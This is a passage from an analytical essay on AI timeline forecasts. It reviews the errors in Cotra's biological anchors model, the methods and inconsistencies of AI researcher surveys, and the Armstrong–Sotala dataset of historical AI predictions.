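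Her main reason was that she now required less of a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop better ones that automated the rest. A model for one field should be smaller than a model for all of them, and programming gives quick feedback, which made short training horizons more plausible. Her strongest reason for expecting long horizons had been her belief that a transformative model would need to master unfamiliar skills efficiently. She still thought that ability would be expensive to train, but no longer thought the first transformative models would need it.

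She also found that her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was too low. It assumed an outdated chip, the rental prices that small customers paid, and computers running at a third of their capacity. Correcting all three made computation nearly ten times cheaper, which alone brings the date forward by about four years on the medium-horizon path above. Deep learning had meanwhile kept improving with scale, on some tests faster than forecasters had predicted.

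One finding suggested a later date. Cotra had assumed that the training data a model needs grows more slowly than its number of parameters (as the parameters to the power 0.8). In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that for the most efficient training the two should grow in proportion. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* disagreed about what this meant for the forecast. If the size of the brain fixes the size of the model, the model needs more data and the date moves later, even though the discovery made training more efficient. If the goal is a certain level of performance, a more efficient way to train can only bring the date forward.

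Cotra suspected that she was updating too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier estimate look unreasonable. She also acknowledged pressure towards earlier dates. Most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late but very little that they were too early.

### Which inputs were wrong?

Cotra's figures for spending and hardware have held up well, but her figure for algorithms has not. This is the main finding of Scott Alexander's March 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The retrospective draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared a later version of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's measurements.

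According to Alexander, the forecasts implied that "effective" computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Actual growth was 10.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures. Computation itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, compared with a forecast of about 1.3 times. Cotra had also left out developers' tendency to make training runs longer.

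Cotra based her mistaken estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks from different years until each matched AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of between two and three and a half years for transformative AI. She reasoned that a large community of researchers had been working directly on a narrow, well-defined test, and that nobody could do the same for transformative AI because nobody had built it. She admitted that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

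The argument was sensible, but it pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that later work found that measured progress varied about tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the computation it required, while tasks at the frontier still had a lot of room for improvement.

Measurements of algorithmic progress still disagree:

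| Source | Computation for the same result halves every | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's forecast for transformative AI | 24 to 42 months | 1.2 to 1.4-fold |
| Superforecasters in 2022, images, 2024 to 2030 | 19 months | 1.5-fold |
| Epoch AI's estimate of December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI's figure in the 2026 retrospective | 8 months | 3-fold |

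Every measured rate is faster than the one Cotra chose. But none of them measures progress towards transformative AI, the quantity she needed, so her reason for caution may still turn out to be right.

Estimates of how fast training computation was growing were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Hadshar cites later analysis with more data that put the doubling time at about six months, and Epoch AI found signs that the faster trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it. Someone who extended OpenAI's trend for a decade would have predicted far too much computation. Cotra avoided most of this error by assuming growth would slow after 2025.

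She forecast spending far better than the superforecasters did two years later. She predicted that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low by 2023. According to one of the replies to Yudkowsky, they expected only $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

Two later calculations show how many years these errors added to the estimate. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model so that AI could speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version and got 2030. On the simple medium-horizon path above, removing the limit on algorithmic progress and setting its rate to threefold a year moves the date from 2044 to 2032, and adding the measured growth in computation moves it to 2030, the same year Crox got. Algorithms therefore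 account for almost all of the change, as Alexander also concludes.

But the 2030 date requires algorithms to become about 60,000 times more efficient between 2020 and 2030, and Cotra allowed for a thousandfold improvement at most on that path. At the measured rate of threefold a year, algorithms would reach that limit during 2026, so either the limit was much too low or the measured rate doesn't apply to the kind of AI she had in mind.

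It is also too early to say that the 2050 forecast was wrong, although its inputs can already be checked and one of them was badly off. Alexander writes that the forecast "no longer seems plausible", but he is comparing it with other people's current forecasts, which mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Transformative AI has not arrived, and Cotra gave it only about an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030. Another reply to Yudkowsky defends a median of about 2045 for AI that meets Cotra's demanding definition.

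No one has settled which anchor is right, either. Alexander dismisses the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. This confuses the length of the tasks a model can complete with the length of the examples it trains on. Today's language models trained mostly by predicting the next word, which is a very short horizon, yet they can handle tasks lasting hours. If anything, this counts in favour of short horizons. The short-horizon anchor was also 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, and developers would reach the equivalent only around the end of 2026, starting from Cotra's 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 and using Epoch AI's growth rates.

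### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that estimates based on biology tend to put AI about thirty years away whatever the evidence. He thought the brain and a computer use computation so differently that we can't learn anything useful about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. If current methods would produce AI only in the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. Yudkowsky later summarised his advice to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

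Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk at the time, replied that critics expected too much precision. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that if a brute-force route to transformative AI becomes affordable this century, that gives a rough latest date, because a cleverer route could only be quicker. Four years later, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50 per cent and accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad. He also argued that a 10 per cent chance by 2036 had been enough to justify acting urgently.

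Another researcher in that exchange called the method the worst way to predict AI except for all the others. He thought its weakest part was the assumption that the gap in performance between natural and human-made things is about the same from one field to another. Open Philanthropy had tested this on a few examples in an eight-page document, and he said it "kinda sorta works", but he wanted to see more cases and a theory of why it should hold. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it does. The anchors are useful for forecasting only if the gap is fairly constant. In that case, the brain is a usable guide to within a few factors of ten, and an error of that size would shift the predicted date by only a decade or so.

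The claim about thirty years does not match the record. Cotra's lead time in 2020 and Kurzweil's in 1999 were both thirty years, but Moravec's hardware date was ten years away in 1974, and his date for human equivalence was forty years away in 1988. Cotra's method did not always give thirty years either, since she cut her lead time to eighteen years as soon as she had new evidence.

A related but stronger criticism is that the model supplies very little of the answer by itself, because it can give any date from 2030 to 2090 depending on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replaced each input with one he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. The superforecasters' inputs gave about 2090. Yudkowsky asked why people who could get either 2030 or 2050 from the same model didn't admit that they had started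 with an intuition and chosen the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Still, people using the model have to say which number they disagree about, which is how Crox could later trace the error to algorithms.

Other critics came closer to identifying the model's error. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and briefly added that its forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition. Moore's law has mattered less than he expected, but the error was in the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing about two years after Cotra, expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used a single fixed value for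 each trend. A range of possible rates would have given much more weight to early dates.

If current forecasts are any guide, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but so far for the wrong reason, since no new method has replaced the training of large networks. Progress has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, but it has been faster than she assumed. Yudkowsky did allow for this, because he argued that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something else did.

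Yudkowsky's accuracy is hard to compare with Cotra's because he gave no considered date. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, but he described the bet as not very serious. One participant in the 2025 exchange took Yudkowsky's implied median to be 2028 to 2030, and suggested counting him as closer if AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without people exists before 2037, and Cotra as closer if it comes later. The participant put the chance of such AI arriving by 2037 at 55 per cent.

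## Why have surveys of researchers so often pointed to mid-century?

Cotra's median date of about 2050 was close to the dates AI researchers had given in surveys for more than a decade. In seven of the nine surveys in the table below, the median date for human-level AI was between 2040 and 2061.

| Survey | Who answered | Target | Median date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | Machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | 80 years |
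| AI@50, 2006 | Participants in a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop | Machines that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 2056 or later | At least 50 years |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 participants in a conference on AGI | Human-level AI, judged partly by the Turing test | 2040 | 31 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | 35 participants in a conference at Oxford | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 years |
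| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 years |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 published researchers | HLMI | 2061 | 45 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 published researchers | HLMI | 2059 | 37 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers | HLMI | 2047 | 24 years |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 published researchers | HLMI | 2042 | 18 years |

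The early surveys were small, and most drew their respondents from conferences on the subject. The AI@50 date is only a minimum, because most participants chose "more than 50 years" or "never". AI Impacts asked about a much harder target than Müller and Bostrom did, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

The AI Impacts series is the best record of how opinion has changed because it has kept the same definition since 2016. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a date of 2059 from that year's answers. In a later paper, Grace and colleagues gave 2060 for the same answers, after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

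### How AI Impacts gets a date

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people they reached, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. The team offered everyone $50 because far more people had replied in a trial run when offered that amount. They kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the future of AI. They also looked for signs that people who replied held different views from those who didn't, and found nothing that would change the results much.

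Respondents to the HLMI question were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also asked to consider whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone would use them, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The question came in two forms. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI was 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, and the other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

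Each person supplied three points on a curve that rises over time from 0 towards 100 per cent. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the points, which gives a smooth curve with a long tail towards later dates. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes one respondent who gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that match every point exactly, and the overall results barely changed.

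The researchers then averaged everyone's curves year by year, and the published date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 per cent. They recorded "never" as 100 million years. Any similarly large number would give the same result, because a "never" answer would still add nothing to the average in any year that matters.

AI Impacts put similar questions to researchers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The report describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 1,198 more respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580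 after removing people invited by mistake.

The 2042 date was therefore 21 months old when it appeared. The survey team also thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The mix of respondents can affect the forecast a good deal. In the 2023 survey, people whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

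### Why the answers land decades away

Respondents tend to answer in round numbers. By Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the median respondent to the fixed-probability question gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. For FAOL, the answers were 40, 70 and 100 years. A person who writes "20 years" is probably giving a rough figure rather than choosing 2043 over 2039. In surveys held between 2009 and 2016, anyone who answered 30, 40 or 50 years gave a date between 2039 and 2066. Researchers who thought only that human-level AI was "some decades away" were therefore likely to give a date around mid-century.

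Only 7.6 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people who treat the future of AI as a cause. But the low figure also means that most of the answers are quick guesses by people who are experts in something else.

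Respondents also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far their views on HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 90 per cent answered "not much" or "a moderate amount". Yet their estimates of how long it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of HLMI ran from 7 years to 50, even without the earliest 15 per cent and the latest 15 per cent.

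Each respondent is also very uncertain, which tends to make the dates later. HLMI can't arrive before the survey but could arrive any time after it, so an unsure forecaster has much more room to add probability to later years than to earlier ones.

Averaging can then produce a date that hardly anyone thinks likely. Suppose five members of a ten-person panel expect human-level AI in the 2030s and the other five expect it in the 2090s. Each member gives their expected decade an 80 per cent chance and spreads the other 20 per cent evenly over the remaining years from 2030 to 2099.

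| By the end of | Early five | Late five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 80% | 3% | 42% |
| 2064 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 2089 | 97% | 20% | 58% |
| 2099 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pooled median is the end of 2064, but the five people in the early group each have a median in 2036, and the five in the late group each have one in 2093. Each of the ten sees only a one-in-six chance that human-level AI will arrive between 2040 and 2089. The pooled median is also very sensitive to a single person's view. If one person moved from the late group to the early group, it would move 23 years earlier, to the end of 2041, even though the other nine had not changed their minds.

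The actual answers on FAOL resemble this example. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100 per cent. He found that opinions on HLMI were spread more evenly, with no such strong split. Quite a few people hold views close to the pooled date for HLMI, so it is less artificial than the one in the example.

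Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because individuals and small groups who studied the question closely reached similar dates. Grace and colleagues cite a median of 2060 from Karnofsky in 2021, Cotra's 2040 and a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters. These forecasts were not independent, since the forecasters belonged to a small community and read each other's work. Still, mid-century dates came from some well-informed people who had thought carefully, as well as from people who answered hastily.

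### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

The main reason to distrust the surveys is that researchers give very different dates for what should be nearly the same event. Jobs are made up of tasks, so full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every job, should come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when they can do every task. But in all four AI Impacts surveys, researchers put FAOL more than half a century later.

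| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have had physical work in mind when thinking about jobs but not when thinking about tasks. Some may have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, although they were instructed not to.

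The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91 in all, named jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Having just thought of a job that seemed especially hard to automate, they may well have chosen a later date for all jobs.

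The 2023 survey used the harder definition of HLMI, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, most professions at the level of a typical human, to the survey's date for HLMI. An earlier date would make sense if respondents had seen that definition.

The date also depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI in 2040, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The individual answers show the same inconsistency. The median answer for how long it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance was 20 years, but the median answer for the chance within 20 years was only 30 per cent. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight,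 which produced the well-known date of 2047.

One change in wording that shouldn't matter can move a date by 17 years, and another can move it by 56, so neither the HLMI date nor the FAOL date is reliable to within a couple of decades. Most researchers probably don't have a settled date in mind but work one out when asked, and their answer depends on what the question makes them think of.

Another survey question gives some reason to take the HLMI date more seriously than the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come while they had been working in it. They extended that rate of progress and got a median of 19 years to human level, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But this method assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, and reaching human level in one area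 of AI is much easier than doing every task.

Adamczewski suggests combining the answers on tasks and jobs. He also takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, although he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

| Method, using the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
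| HLMI and FAOL combined, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His date for FAOL by the original method is 2110, not the published 2116. The date of 2843 is so late because it comes from averaging the respondents' probabilities. Some respondents think full automation will take many centuries or never happen. If more than a fifth of all respondents give it almost no chance by a given year, the average for that year can't reach 80 per cent, however sure the others are.

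Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received much more publicity than the FAOL one, so most people who know of the survey have heard only the earlier date. Combining the two into a single date, 2073, corrects for that but doesn't resolve the contradiction between them. His other recommendation, to stop reporting a single year, is better. He would say instead that researchers think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20 per cent) and likely by 2103 (80 per cent). He would also report how much they disagree. For 2048, a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1 per cent and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

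### The 13-year jump

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. In the six years before that it had moved by only one year.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys reflected a real shift in opinion. OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between them, and the wording of the question stayed the same. The 2023 survey covered four more venues, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Grace and colleagues found that the shift among people who were given fixed probabilities was much too large to be explained by chance. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents, who were given fixed years, expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 for the combined 2022 sample. This counts against the idea that experts repeat the same distant date whatever happens in the field.

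But the other answers moved by very different amounts. The dates for the 32 narrower tasks in the same surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The year with a 10 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, while the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier.

Small changes of opinion can move the median date a long way because the pooled curve is so flat. By Adamczewski's figures for HLMI, the average probability takes 63 years to rise from 50 to 80 per cent, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, raising every respondent's probabilities by only about six points would make the median date 13 years earlier. The curve is somewhat steeper near the median, so the real change in opinion was probably larger, but still much smaller than a 13-year shift in one year suggests.

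Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. Researchers answering either question had seen the same six years of progress in AI, so at least one of these changes probably had little to do with that progress.

The surveys therefore show clearly that by 2023 researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner, but not whether they expected it 5 years sooner or 20. The further move to 2042 by December 2024 suggests that the change was not just a passing reaction to ChatGPT.

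### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, several times a year. In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists at 80 per cent. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

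People who quote only "2050" leave out that assumption. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and would therefore have an overall median date later than 2050.

The Institute's definition is also demanding, because AGI must outperform the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who expected AI to manage this in all but one of those occupations by 2030, and in the last one by 2050, would have to answer 2050. The same experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They evidently expect AI to be very useful long before it meets the Institute's definition of AGI.

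The Cybernews poll of October 2026 used an easier definition, asked a different group of people, and produced a much earlier date. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031. A news site's poll of 103 people is weak evidence, but it suggests that mid-century is no longer the usual answer when researchers are asked about ordinary human competence at intellectual work.

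Forecasts of what a panel will agree on can be hard to interpret. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the Institute's panel to the public, readers including the blogger titotal criticised an earlier question of this kind. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average estimate was 23 per cent, which the Institute reported as if experts thought rapid progress had a 23 per cent chance of happening. But someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report.

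The AGI question avoids that error because respondents give the probability of a majority, not the size of a share. But their answers still predict when experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra show how long such agreement might take. The advantage of the Institute's question is that a panel vote will eventually settle it, whereas nobody has said how to decide whether machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than people.

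## Has human-level AI always been predicted about twenty years ahead?

Surveys have given median dates anywhere from 18 to 80 years ahead, which doesn't fit the sceptics' frequent claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from dates that people volunteered in public, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. They also reported that the most common lead time was 15 to 25 years, which has held up better but describes only some of the people who make predictions.

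### How 257 statements became 95 dates

The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, counting philosophical arguments such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave anything like a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong (2012) warned in *AI timeline predictions* that very few of those came in a convenient form, such as a year with a 50 per cent chance attached.

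He therefore reduced each one to a single year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, published the spreadsheet along with his rules:

| What the source gave | Year Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50 per cent chance | That year |
| The opinions of several experts | The median expert's year |
| A date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligence | That date, without correction |
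| An unclear phrase, such as "within thirty years" | The end date or the midpoint, depending on the context |

These rules are reasonable, but they leave out a lot of information. Someone who said "between 2020 and 2100" looks as sure as someone who said "2060". A poll of 63 computer scientists counts no more than a single remark by a futurist. The collection also mixes dates for machines well below human level with dates for machines far above it, which Armstrong accepted because there were roughly equal numbers of each.

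The collection also leaves out anyone who gave no date. Armstrong noted that people in the early days of computing were quite willing to say AI was impossible. Those sceptics don't appear on his graph, so the early predictions on it come mostly from optimists.

Armstrong encouraged others to work out their own median dates from the raw statements and compare them with his. One of the 95 predictions was his own, made in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted himself as a non-expert and said he no longer stood by the date.

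### A cluster, but not a rule

The published counts are for lead times of 16 to 25 years, although the paper's abstract says 15 to 25.

| Armstrong and Sotala's label | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-expert | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

If people had spread their dates evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year band would have held about 13 per cent of them, so there is a real cluster. But 61 of the 95 predictions fell outside it. Armstrong and Sotala stressed how much the experts disagreed, with predictions often fifty years apart. In the body of the paper they called the experts' preference for 16 to 25 years "weak evidence".

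They also described a common explanation for the cluster. A date about twenty years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career. This may well be true of some people, but the data can't confirm it, because someone who honestly expected AI in twenty years would have given the same answer.

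By 2012, 15 of the predictions had expired and failed. Their lead times had much the same pattern as those of the whole collection, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Predictions with short lead times expire sooner, so failed predictions should have shorter lead times than the rest even if the way people make predictions never changes.

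Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions would have failed:

| Lead time | Made | Failed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 3 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 |

In this example people's habits stayed the same, yet the failed predictions look different from the full set. For the two to look alike, later predictors would have had to choose shorter lead times than earlier ones. Taken at face value, then, the resemblance Armstrong and Sotala found suggests that predictions had changed over time, the opposite of what they concluded. But there were only 15 failures and the comparison was made by eye, so I would not put much weight on either reading.

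Armstrong's first write-up did mention one difference, that none of the failed predictions had a very long lead time. He attributed this to early predictors never looking more than fifty years ahead, rather than to too little time having passed. But the collection begins in 1950, so no prediction with a lead time of more than 62 years could have expired by 2012.

### The column that did not mean "expert"

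Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but it did have columns for how each person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts. Sotala thought that this label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

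As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covered experts who gave an opinion without further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. The other 33 predictions therefore included many by experts who had offered a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each had predictions in both groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AGI, was in the non-expert group, while the expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed *Life* interview.

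Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label did have something to do with expertise. Still, the groups were too mixed to show whether experts predict differently from other people. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that people who gave reasons named much the same dates as people who didn't. Grace thought even this was unsurprising, because whether someone explains a prediction on a given occasion depends largely on chance.

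Armstrong then regrouped the predictions using AI Impacts' categories, which go by what each person worked on:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He concluded that every group except "others" still favoured 10 to 25 years. But this band is 50 per cent wider than the original and holds the same 36 per cent of predictions, so the cluster looks weaker than it did in 2012. The groups are also tiny. The percentages match 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. The contrast between AGI researchers and people outside the field is suggestive, but a few different choices about whom to include could change it considerably.

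The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts predict no better than amateurs, but it doesn't show that they predict well. Grace didn't have time to repeat the analysis with a proper list of experts.

By then the original claim had spread. Brooks, a roboticist, had cited it as evidence that experts and non-experts predict alike, and concluded that everyone was guessing. The spreadsheet counted Brooks himself as both an expert and a non-expert, which he doesn't seem to have known. The claim also appears in the abstract of a reprint, *How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015).

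### What the cleaned data show

AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing survey results, duplicates, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years. It then added a few predictions that the original search had missed, bringing the total to 65.

The median lead time in this set is 30 years, not 20, counting to the earliest year in which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The year of a prediction explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in lead time (a correlation of 0.13). Predictions made before and after 2000 also have very similar lead times. For any given number of years ahead, the shares of predictions in the two groups that put AI within that time differ by at most 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance.

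This is weaker support for the saying than it looks, because most of the 65 people made their predictions within twenty years of one another, so the collection provides little evidence about how lead times changed between 1950 and 2012. The few early predictions suggest that they did change. All six from before 1980 that could be measured in this way had lead times shorter than 30 years. If lead times had not changed, the chance of that would be 1.6 per cent, the same as the chance of six coin tosses all coming up heads.

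The typical date also depends heavily on who makes the prediction. Among people who made predictions from 2000 onwards, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, or 22 and 40 years ahead when measured from 2011. People who think AGI is close are probably more likely to work on it, and this alone could produce much of the cluster around twenty years.

### Why public dates come earlier than survey dates

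AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. The survey dates were later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in one. In the other three, they fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts put the overall difference at roughly a decade.

That figure is very approximate. Some of the ranges were about thirty years wide, and interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012 counted both as a survey and as public statements. The true gap may be larger, because the date recorded for a public statement can be later than the one the speaker expects.

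AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two good reasons to expect a gap in this direction: optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Only the second should make public statements differ from surveys of the same experts, since the researchers surveyed were also mostly hopeful enough to enter the field. The difference was large in 1972, when the median answer in the poll was 50 years and the optimists in print were all giving less than 30.

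Differences in the questions could also account for some of it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which lead times were 57 per cent shorter when respondents were given a probability and asked for a year than when they were given a year and asked for a probability. AI Impacts found the same effect of wording in 2023. In a model of the 2019 answers that also included the respondents' backgrounds, the form of the question was the only significant predictor. People who make predictions outside surveys have even more freedom, because they also choose the question.

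### Do people predict AI just before they die?

A rival theory is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had noticed that several of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each predictor would turn 70. According to Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched for every predictor. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

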